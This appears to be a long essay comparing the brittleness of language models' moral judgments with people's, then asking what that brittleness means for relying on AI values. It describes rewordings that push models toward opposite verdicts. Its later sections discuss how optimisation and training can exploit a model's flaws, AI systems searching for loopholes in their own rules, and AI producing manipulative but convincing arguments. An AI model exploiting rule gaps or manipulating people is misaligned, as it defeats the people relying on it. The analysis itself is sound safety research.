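Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) that trivial edits rarely change a model's verdict, but retelling the story often does. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge who was at fault in 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum. A model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

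Surface edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the post from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Short remarks meant to push the blame a particular way changed 10.8%, sometimes in the direction opposite to the one intended. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

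When the models judged the original posts three times, they failed to give the same verdict all three times for 8.3% of posts on average. van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat most of the changes after surface edits as noise. However, this figure isn't directly comparable to the rate of change after surface edits, which compares one new run with the majority of the three earlier runs. When a model wavers between two verdicts on a post, three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than a new run is to differ from their majority. By a rough calculation, noise alone would change about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts, so the surface edits probably did cause a few of the changes. Changing the point of view changed far more verdicts than noise could explain.

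The changes in point of view were less clearly irrelevant. A first-person post gives one side of a quarrel, and a reader may reasonably allow for that. The same events told in the third person sound more like a neutral report. The retellings also removed the forum's language, including its usual closing question, so they changed more than the narrator's perspective.

The way the experimenters asked for a verdict also affected the result. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets out the model's task, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the post, with no instructions, the verdict implied by their advice differed 55% of the time. They also blamed the narrator less often, in 9.2% of cases compared with 38.2%.

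These three figures probably overstate how unstable the models are on typical posts. They come from a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, but in the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable. The 55% figure also relies on another model to sort free-form advice into categories. This is hard even for people, and two who tried it agreed on only 66% of the replies.

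Four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the altered posts to people, so we don't know whether 24.3% is high by human standards. The closest comparison is the finding that people reversed 14% of their "should" or "should not" ratings when they saw the same dilemmas again a week later. Across all the changes to the posts, models changed 12.4% of their verdicts, and 58% of those changes altered whether the narrator was to blame. That makes about 7% of all verdicts. The stories and scales were too different for us to conclude that the models are steadier than people, but the figures don't show that they are less steady.

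Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about how closely models' moral judgments match people's do not hold up, because the experiments did not separate these effects from moral preferences.

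Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, came closest to an adversarial attack using moral language. They recorded which option a model chose, then retold the story in terms of values that favoured the other option. Their controls were paraphrases that favoured neither option. On moral dilemmas, the value-laden retellings changed 33% to 43% of choices in three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), compared with 12% to 14% for the paraphrases.

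The direction of the rewording therefore mattered, as it did for perturbed images. Making the consequences more vivid changed the models' choices about as often as paraphrasing did. But the value-laden retellings may have changed more than the presentation. In one, a post with "harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". A person who believed the second description would have less reason to remove the post.

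### When models miss a change of meaning

A model can also fail to change its verdict when it should. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of behaviour so that the meaning changed. In one, they changed a man's reason for cutting off a local elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the altered descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur.

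Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original descriptions, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the models judged behaviour almost exactly as people do.

The models had changed their ratings too little. The average human rating moved by 2.20 points per description, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. These examples compare people with GPT-4o mini:

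| Original and altered behaviour | Average human rating | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win / running on the course to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

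Some of the altered descriptions were strange, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People may have rated these near zero because they didn't know what to make of them, which would count as a large shift without showing any moral insight. But strangeness can't explain the marathon case, because marathon runners normally run the course to win, and GPT-4o mini rated doing so as harshly as cheating.

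It is unclear why the models missed the changes. They may have responded to the overall similarity of the sentences, as Schröder and colleagues believe, or they may have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the instructions said that surprising words were not errors. The experiment tested only models that are now old, so its figures are not a reliable guide to current ones.

Centaur's results complicate the explanation for the "no" bias. Centaur did not share the chatbot version's biases in the experiments by Cheung and colleagues, but here its ratings moved hardly more than those of Llama, the model it was built from. A model trained on people's answers can evidently lack a particular unhumanlike bias and still miss distinctions that people notice.

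### Why a test for shortcuts needs both kinds of change

A shortcut can make a model look either unstable or perfectly stable, depending on what the experimenter changes. A program that calls an act wrong whenever the description contains the word "kill" would give the same verdict if we changed the weather, added an irrelevant sentence or altered the names. It would do very well in a test made up only of such surface edits. But it would also call it wrong to kill time at an airport, and we would discover that error only by changing the meaning while keeping the word.

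Testing only changes of meaning would be just as misleading, because a program that changed its verdict whenever any word changed would pass every time. We therefore need to measure how often a verdict changes when it should and how often it changes when it shouldn't. A program that always answers "wrong" changes its verdict 0% of the time in both cases, and one that tosses a coin does so 50% of the time in both. The difference between the two rates is zero for each program, because neither can tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

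Experimenters should make both kinds of change to the same stories. Otherwise, the difference between a model's two rates could reflect the choice of stories, for example if one set is easier. People should judge the altered stories too, because whether a change matters morally is often disputable.

The groups of claims that Saim and Jiang used come close to this design. Within each group, a small change of wording determines whether a claim is reasonable, and the added emotion should not affect that. The low reversal rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash suggest that these models could respond to the change of wording without the emotion altering their judgments. However, the claims come from a collection published in 2020, so they may have been in the models' training data, and new claims would make a harder test.

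### People and models side by side

The measures differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row. A dash means the study did not report a comparable human figure.

| Change | Shift in people | Shift in models |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about not doing something instead of doing it (Cheung and colleagues) | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |
| Spelling out the benefit of breaking a rule (Sauter and Schirmer) | +8.3 points | Mostly +5 to +15 points |
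| Describing suffering vividly (Sauter and Schirmer) | +10.5 points | Mostly +5 to +15 points |
| Replacing strangers with family or others close to the reader (Sauter and Schirmer) | +12.2 points | Mostly +5 to +15 points |
| Giving the narrator a positive emotion, 1 to 7 scale (Saim and Jiang) | +0.20 (four people) | −0.12 to +1.21 |
| Giving the narrator a negative emotion, 1 to 7 scale (Saim and Jiang) | +0.25 (four people) | −1.15 to +0.15 |
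| Making a surface edit (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | – | 7.5% of verdicts |
| Changing the point of view (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | – | 24.3% of verdicts |
| Asking for the explanation first (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | – | 22.8% of verdicts |
| Retelling a moral dilemma in terms of opposing values (Hwang and colleagues) | – | 33% to 43% of choices |
| Altering a few words so that the meaning changes, −4 to +4 scale (Schröder and colleagues) | 2.20 | 0.42 to 1.25 |

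## Whether brittleness can show that a concept is not humanlike

The argument from brittleness depends on the premise that anything with the humanlike concept would keep its verdict when only something irrelevant changed. People do not meet that standard, so the premise is false as stated. One could defend it by saying that people whose moral verdicts change in this way lack the concept of wrongness. But then many professional philosophers would lack it too, and it would hardly be the human concept any more.

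Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls the mistake behind such premises *anthropofabulation*, judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. The idea comes from research on animal minds. Experimenters have compared children on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas, and overlooked how much the lap might help. Buckner thinks critics of neural networks do something similar when they count adversarial examples against networks without examining human perception as sceptically.

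Brittleness could still be evidence that a machine lacks a humanlike concept, because a weaker premise might be true of people and exclude some machines. Perhaps anything with the concept would change its verdict no more often than people do, or would change it in the same cases. Perhaps it would recover with time or reflection, or would change its verdict only in response to cues that are informative in ordinary life.

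### Changing no more often than people do

A hypothetical example shows what we can learn from how often a judge gives inconsistent verdicts. Suppose we describe each of several cases in two equivalent ways. A judge with the humanlike concept gives different verdicts on the two descriptions, or "flips", for 20% of these pairs, and a judge with some nonhuman concept flips for 60%. We don't know which judge we have, so we test it on ten pairs.

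If we know only that the judge flipped at least once in ten trials, we have learned almost nothing about whether it is humanlike. The humanlike judge would do that with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 and the nonhuman one with probability 1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999, so the evidence favors the nonhuman judge by only about 1.1 to 1.

Hearing that it flipped exactly six times is very different. Each flip is three times as likely to come from the nonhuman judge (0.6 / 0.2), and each consistent pair is half as likely to (0.4 / 0.8). Together, the ten results favor the nonhuman judge by

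3⁶ × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 46 to 1.

Someone who had thought the two judges equally likely should now be about 98% sure that this one is nonhuman. But if it had flipped exactly once, the results would have favored the humanlike judge by about 171 to 1. A screenshot of a chatbot contradicting itself could come from either test, so we can't conclude much from it unless we know how many other pairs the person who took it tried.

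A single failure can matter more if people almost never make it. If people flip on a particular pair 2% of the time and the nonhuman judge still flips 60% of the time, one flip on that pair favors the nonhuman judge by 30 to 1. But this holds only if the experimenter chose the pair in advance. Someone who tried a hundred such pairs on a humanlike judge would find at least one flip 87% of the time.

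These odds depend heavily on how often each kind of judge flips. If humanlike judges flipped on 40% of the pairs instead of 20%, six flips would favor the nonhuman judge by only a little over 2 to 1, so we have to measure the human rate rather than guess it. The odds also assume that flips are independent. If the ten pairs were all rewordings of one dilemma, and a judge that flipped on one flipped on all of them, ten flips would be no more evidence than one, and would favor the nonhuman judge by 3 to 1.

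Some flips are also noise, so *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separately measures how much a model's choices vary when the same prompt is repeated and how much they vary when irrelevant details change.

Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently the newest models answer easy questions. Their 544 questions test skills such as counting and reading signs, and are grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three close variants, which change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The best five models could solve every family when given several tries, so a lack of ability does not explain why they averaged 85.8% for consistent answers instead of 100%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could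 solve and what it solved reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

For the best models, much of this gap comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time and fails at random will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. People who make occasional mistakes would lose points in the same way.

The choice of questions also put the models at a disadvantage. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to people. They didn't look for questions that people tend to get wrong. A test made of questions that people had failed and models had not, such as long multiplication problems, would make people look unreliable.

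People no longer clearly outperform AI models on trick questions in plain text. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions. Its website used to say that this score beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but its makers have crossed that claim out.

Even if a fair test found that a model's verdicts flip more often than people's, that would not prove that the model's concept is not humanlike. People who are tired or distracted might change their verdicts more often than usual, but they still have the same concepts. We have to rule out causes of this kind before using a high flip rate as evidence about a concept.

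### What a system knows and what it shows

The standard tool for ruling out other explanations of a failure is the distinction between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the competence to do so.

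Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to make this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. So experimenters use puppet shows instead. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know that unsupported objects fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence of missing knowledge than chimpanzees' failure to speak, because the vocal tract can't explain it.

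Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair. Experimenters can give machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they put a simulated retina in front of their networks. They can give people a machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did by making them choose from a network's labels. Or they can adapt the task separately for people and machines.

In Firestone's example of adapting the task, the task is to recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph. People do well as the piece shrinks until it reaches a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks given the same pieces got worse gradually, which suggested that they recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But the experimenters had chosen the pieces by testing people. When other researchers chose pieces by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed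 too. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn more generally that using people as the reference point can distort how experimenters interpret their results.

Testing people and networks under fair conditions does not remove every difference between them. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, put similar constraints on both and varied how long people saw each picture. Recent models could match or beat people under conditions that suited machines, but they struggled with some real-world categories unless they were trained further or given a tailored version of the task.

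One of Firestone's cases shows only what a type of network can learn. Many networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant", but networks trained on pictures in which texture was useless went by shape and labelled it "cat". Firestone concludes that the original networks could have used shape, but that their training had never required it. That is true of the type, but an original network still labels the picture "elephant", and training another network differently does not change what the original has learned about cats.

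*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* discusses the same argument. If a network relies on texture because its training pictures rewarded doing so, we can't infer that networks in general see differently from people. The paper leaves open whether the known mismatches between networks and people come from real differences or from unfair tests.

A more basic worry is that, without limits, the distinction between competence and performance would excuse any failure. Whatever a system gets wrong, a defender can say that it has the concept but something stopped it from showing it. We could say this even of a coin tossed to decide whether an act is cruel. Buckner adds that people can define a competence in different ways, so two researchers may seem to disagree about the facts when they really disagree about which abilities matter.

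The distinction is testable if people who use it must name the obstacle, remove it, and accept the result. Firestone agrees, and describes a failure that seems to count. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one was inside the other, but they did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one same-different problem that people solve after six examples, the best network was still no better than chance after a million.

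None of Firestone's three remedies would help here. People did better than the networks, so giving the networks human limits would be pointless. People and networks chose between the same two answers. The shapes were not tailored to people, and even ducklings and insects can solve similar problems. Firestone does not rule out that some other test would reveal the ability, but there are few reasons left to blame this test for the networks' worse performance.

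Even this result is about particular networks given a particular amount of training. Firestone notes that other researchers had found a brute-force way for similar networks to succeed. Earlier researchers had suggested that visual reasoning requires feedback connections, but Funke and colleagues argue that it may not.

Two of the experiments on moral judgment include tests of this kind. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer showed a reliable tendency to reject whatever the question proposed. The answer format had caused the earlier flips, so they are weak evidence about the model's moral concepts. But when Schröder and colleagues changed "to shame him" to "to shave him", the models mostly ignored the change, even though they had been told that surprising words were not errors. That instruction should have kept them from treating "shave" as a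 mistake.

### Changing in the same cases

A defender of the argument could instead say that anything with the humanlike concept would waver where people waver. This premise best fits the definition of a humanlike concept, which requires the same verdicts and the same extension to new cases. A system can pass a test of rates and still fail this one. Reznik and colleagues tested only classifiers that training had made harder to fool, and these still agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. Reznik and colleagues conclude that we should evaluate robustness and agreement with people separately.

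The premise can't require a perfect match, because people don't all waver on the same cases. A fair version is that a system with the concept agrees with a typical person about as well as another person does.

Even then, some people would fail because of a difference in their senses rather than in their concepts. A colour-blind person may misjudge which tomatoes are ripe, in cases where hardly anyone else would, and still have the same concept of ripeness. Using cases that both sides can perceive clearly would avoid this problem. Reznik and colleagues came close to this, since their pictures contained recognisable objects and people could look for as long as they liked. Poor eyesight is therefore unlikely to explain why people disagreed with the classifiers.

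Making the same mistakes as people is also weaker evidence that a model has humanlike concepts if the model could have copied those mistakes. Many textbooks and articles describe the disease problem and its usual answers, so a language model could have learned which answer usually goes with which wording. It would then show the human framing effect without judging the case as people do. New cases, for which nobody has published the human answers, are a much better test.

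Some of the models' mistakes seem to follow a common pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts at visual reasoning tasks into 11 causes. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically about 80% of the failures had the same cause. To call this pattern nonhuman, we would have to know how people fail on the same tasks. If people rarely failed, or failed for other reasons, that would be stronger evidence against humanlike concepts than the quirks of a single network.

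### Recovering with time or reflection

First impressions are often wrong, so perhaps we should look for humanlike concepts only in considered judgments. People mostly meet this standard in vision. Veerabadran and colleagues note that under ordinary conditions, the main content of a picture influences people's answers so strongly that they ignore the perturbation. But even in the untimed cat and dog test, the perturbation caused about five extra errors per hundred pictures.

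An ordinary image classifier cannot recover, because it gives the same answer however long the picture is shown. Models that reason before answering can use more time, but Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) shows that thinking longer can help very little when a model can't see what it needs to see. Six models attempted 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in a picture, at their highest effort settings. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models may do better, and the test measures how hard the problems are for models, not whether they recover from a perturbation. Still, it gives no sign that models can make up for poor perception by thinking longer, as people do by looking longer.

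In moral judgment, by contrast, people don't reliably recover. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, wording swayed philosophers and other academics just as much when they had to reflect first. The instructions even mentioned "different ways of describing the case", which is close to telling people what the experiment was about. They also cite Reyna and colleagues (2014), who found that intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects in the disease problem than college students were.

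Failure to recover is therefore much better evidence of a nonhuman concept when the test uses altered images than when it uses moral dilemmas. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of people and 80% of networks still misname an altered picture after a long look. If we test equal numbers of each, a viewer who fails to recover is 16 times as likely to be a network as a person. But if half of people and half of models still follow the wording of a dilemma after reflection, we can't use failure to recover to tell them apart. A model that overcame the wording completely would be more consistent than people, and so less like them.

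Part of this contrast may come from how researchers built the tests. They computed the visual perturbations by searching for weak spots in networks, whereas psychologists devised the moral framings by guessing what would sway people. The perturbations that swayed people most, those of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, still worked when people looked slightly longer, but it is unknown whether they would with unlimited viewing.

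Looking longer also differs from thinking longer. A second look at a cat gives the viewer new information, such as the shape of its ears, but someone who rereads "400 people will die" gets the same words again. The moral counterpart of a second look might be reading the other description as well. The participants also reflected fairly briefly, typically for about a minute and a half on the first trolley case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, or changing how choices are presented, may work better than reflection.

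### Changing only for informative cues

A defender might accept that people waver but argue that this is reasonable, because the cues that sway them usually carry information. In the disease problem, for example, people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved." On this view, people with the humanlike concept may follow a normally useful cue even when an experimenter has made it useless.

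Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons to doubt that this reading explains their results. If people took the numbers as minimums, the wording should have affected their answers to the first and second problems equally, but it affected the second less. Experts who presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact should also have been less affected by the wording, but they were not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open the possibility that other excuses work better.

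Even if the premise were true of people, it would exclude very few machines. Shortcuts are informative in familiar cases, so a network that diagnosed pneumonia from the metal token in the X-rays would satisfy the premise without having a doctor's concept of pneumonia.

Adversarial perturbations raise the same difficulty. Ilyas and colleagues found that the features these perturbations alter predict the correct labels of ordinary pictures. Buckner argues that we therefore can't assume a network's verdict on an adversarial picture is a mistake. People may ignore these features only because their senses or minds aren't sharp enough to use them. Buckner suggests that similar features may have helped AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, outperform scientists who had spent their careers on the problem. We don't think less of Einstein for seeing things in equations that other people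 missed, so Buckner sees no reason to think a network less intelligent for having such an ability.

Buckner offers a simpler explanation for some attacks. Slightly rotating, rescaling or smoothing an altered picture often removes the effect, which suggests that the network is too sensitive to the exact position of each pixel. For the nonsense images, Buckner proposes that networks may judge resemblance as people do, but don't distinguish between resembling something and looking like a real example of it. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find that distinction hard, and nobody had trained the networks to make it.

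Buckner uses these arguments against the charge that networks only fake intelligence, and they work well for that purpose. They give less support to the view that the networks' concepts are humanlike. An adult's concept of a duck includes knowing that a duck-shaped inkblot is not a duck. A network that can't make the distinction lacks that part of the concept, even if the failure has an innocent explanation. The same goes for a network that sorts pictures by features people can't detect. Buckner claims only that some popular arguments against a deep similarity between networks and people fail, not that the similarity has been shown.

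One could fix the premise by counting only cues that are informative *to people*. That would rule out features too fine for anyone to see, and probably the hospital token, since doctors don't diagnose pneumonia from it. But the premise would then say that a system with the humanlike concept is swayed only by the cues that sway people. We could test that only by checking whether the system and people are swayed in the same cases, so this premise would become the earlier one about location.

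### From images to moral concepts

Most of the clearest evidence that machines fail where people do not comes from pictures, and it may not carry over to moral concepts. An attacker can combine thousands of pixel changes, each too small for anyone to notice. To change a text, the attacker has to replace a whole word or sentence, which readers can see and which may alter the facts of the case. So people can often dispute whether a change to a moral story is irrelevant, while nobody thinks that a faint pattern of pixels turns a bus into an ostrich.

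Visual failures also seem to arise mostly before abstract reasoning begins. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* traces 53% of the failures in its tasks to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. A model that misreads a picture may still reason well from that misreading. But another 41% of the failures came from not inferring something that the picture did not directly show. One of the 11 causes of failure is misjudging people's intent, which would also cause trouble in moral cases.

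Language models give very stable answers to some evaluative questions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire in its published wording and in a paraphrase, ten times each. The average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99 and differed by only 0.15 scale points on average. These results are far more stable than those of image classifiers that change their label nearly every time. However, the paraphrases were not designed to change the answers, and average scores can stay the same while individual answers change. On a wider set of positions, the models gave conflicting answers 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

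Both domains are involved when a model makes a moral judgment about a picture. Suppose someone asks a model whether a photograph shows an act of cruelty, and a perturbation makes the model mistake a man beating a dog for a man beating a carpet. The model will probably say that nothing is wrong. A person who saw the same scene through thick fog might say so too, and we would blame the fog. To test the model's concept of cruelty, we would have to tell it in words that the man is beating a dog and ask again.

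## What shared brittleness means for relying on a model's values

Suppose a health ministry asks a language model to choose between the two programs in the disease problem. The model usually picks the sure program when the question is worded in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when it is worded in terms of deaths. If the model isn't just repeating textbook answers, this pattern is evidence that it judges the problem much as people do. The pattern is also a reason not to let the model decide, because whoever drafts the question can choose the answer by changing the wording.

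A model's moral concepts could resemble ours without being safe to rely on. Human brittleness removes one objection to the resemblance, but it isn't evidence of safety and may be evidence against it. Safety also depends on what the model does with its concepts. Judging a plan that someone else proposes is less risky than searching many plans for the one that scores highest.

### Average and worst-case agreement

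Average agreement is how often a model and people give the same verdict on ordinary cases. Worst-case agreement is how close their verdicts are on the case where they differ most. A model can have very high average agreement and very low worst-case agreement.

For example, suppose a model and a group of people both score plans for running a city. Their scores match on all but one plan in 10,000. People give those rare plans 0 out of 10, but the model gives them 10 and every other plan 9 or less. If we tested the model on 1,000 random plans, we would have about a 90% chance of finding no disagreement.

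Now suppose the model chooses the best of *n* random plans. It will choose a terrible one whenever there is one among them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a terrible plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

The model's judgment is equally good in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. This would also be true of a person with the same flaw, but a person might think of ten plans where a machine considers 100,000. So a machine exactly as brittle as a person could be much more dangerous.

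The example assumes that the model's mistakes make bad plans look good. The direction of the errors can matter more than their number, because if the model only underrated a few good plans, it would choose another good one and little would be lost.

### The parallel with adversarial images

Some researchers see adversarial images as a small, measurable version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. People can recognise a cat or an act of cruelty but can't write down a complete rule for either, so they teach machines largely by example. The machine then agrees with people on nearly all new examples of the usual kind. But an attacker who follows a vision network's gradient can quickly find images that the network gets badly wrong, though nobody would come across them by chance. If moral judgments learned from examples have similar faults, testing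 a model on ordinary dilemmas will not reveal them.

The best evidence for this worry is how hard the faults have been to remove from image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests exposed most of the past decade's quick-fix defences as flawed, and that these defences contributed little measurable progress. Researchers struggled even though anyone can see that a picture shows a bus. Errors about cruelty should be harder to find and repair, because people disagree about the right answer.

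The weakest step in the argument is concluding that if a model has such faults, something will find them. An adversarial image needs an attacker, and most users of a model are not attacking it. But training can find these faults without an attacker. Developers often have one model score another's answers and then train the second model to get high scores. This training will favour any answers that the scoring model overrates.

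A flaw may matter less in the model that ultimately performs the task. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an aligned system that others could fool would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and fix the weakness. The essay also considers whether even superintelligent systems might be unable to become robust. They might then exploit one another constantly, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree not to attack. It favors developing alignment methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable.

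### Why imperfect values might be good enough

People get by with brittle judgments. A philosopher whose verdict on the trolley problem depends on the order in which the cases are presented can still be a kind parent and an honest colleague. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes a related point about the values of advanced AI. Different people would probably hold somewhat different values even after long reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other person deciding the future. Anyone predicting disaster therefore has to show that an AI's values will be too far from ours, not just that they will be imperfect. Grace accepts that nobody knows how close they need to be.

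Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single part could ruin the whole. If our dislike of boredom were left out, for instance, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but that networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person listing human values might forget boredom, but a system that learns from many examples is less likely to leave such things out.

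This is good evidence about typical outputs, but it doesn't tell us what would happen if a system searched for the highest-scoring output. The network that called a pattern of red lines a baseball could recognise ordinary baseballs, but its concept failed when a search pushed it to an extreme. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, reports that current AI systems respond quite reasonably when asked for the most cat-like image possible. But he thinks the better test is probably a gradient search for the image that a network scores highest, and says it is unclear how humanlike the results would look if the same search were run on people.

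Grace also compares AI systems with corporations, which are powerful, pursue goals that don't match humanity's, and can do things no individual can. If the usual argument for AI catastrophe were sound as stated, it should apply to corporations too, yet few people expect them to end the world. One could answer that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them, but Grace says the argument about AI must then mention this difference.

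A model that is as steady as people may be steady enough to assist them but not to replace them. Human brittleness is tolerable partly because other people can object, appeal or refuse to cooperate. A judge advised by a model can still notice a strange recommendation, but replacing the judge removes that check. Nor can we assume that models are as steady as people, since the models tested by Cheung and colleagues were more easily swayed by wording than people were.

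*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* offers a more general reason for hope. If people can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AI systems probably can too, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. This argument is persuasive if the systems also work under humanlike conditions. People have mostly made moral decisions slowly, with limited power and few options. A system with our judgment but far more power and more options might not do as well as we have.

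### Rejecting bad actions instead of maximizing good outcomes

Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, argues that a concept must be more accurate if it is to be maximized than if it is only used to sort cases. A slightly wrong concept of "cat" may sort almost every photograph correctly, even if the image that fits it best looks nothing like a cat. Safe AI systems could use moral concepts for sorting. They would follow instructions and reject unacceptable actions, rather than rearrange the world to maximize some measure of goodness.

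Carlsmith imagines one AI that refuses to be dishonest and another that refuses to be "schmonest", a concept that gave the same verdicts as dishonesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI could still be safe if the two concepts also agree in the unfamiliar cases it actually meets. We already rely on this with people, because two honest friends may disagree about strange hypothetical lies and still both be trustworthy. Image classifiers also handle many new photographs well, although adversarial images fool them. Carlsmith adds that an AI capable of destroying the world would have to be far more reliable than an image classifier.

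A system pursuing some other goal may end up searching for gaps in its own rules. Suppose we ask an AI to make as much money as possible without being dishonest, and 10,000 dishonest plans would each earn more than any honest one. If the AI considers every plan and recognises 99.9% of the dishonest ones, it will choose one of the ten or so it missed. Carlsmith discusses this as the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and treats it as one of the two biggest obstacles to this approach. The other is giving the rule enough weight to override the goal without making the AI too cautious to be useful.

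Carlsmith hopes that developers can reduce the problem by limiting what the AI can do, so that there are fewer dangerous plans to block. He also points out that critics haven't shown that a slightly wrong rule against seizing power would probably lead to catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of confident pessimism, but it doesn't show that the rule would hold. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have motives alien to us.

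### When human values are the weak point

A more pessimistic argument is that human values are something like a trained network. They developed in a limited range of circumstances, so our judgments may be almost arbitrary outside that range. A model that copied our values perfectly would have the same fault.

Even an AI that sincerely wanted to help could then do harm. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent entertainment that is much harder to resist than social media. While trying to find out what we most want, it could in effect be searching for things our values overrate. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing.

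Other people could use AI to exploit the same weaknesses deliberately. A manipulator can easily check whether the target has adopted the desired view. Defence is harder because it requires telling manipulation apart from useful information and honest argument. People could protect themselves by refusing to listen to anyone, but then they would stop learning from others.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith shows that a common argument against trusting AI values also applies to people. The argument is that two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but favor different outcomes when someone searches a vast range of possibilities for the best one. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, often agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss,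 while negative utilitarians might leave it empty.

One could conclude that the argument exaggerates the danger of small differences, or that nobody should have that much power. Carlsmith thinks many people would do much better than the argument implies, but also warns against judging people or AIs by what they would do as all-powerful rulers.

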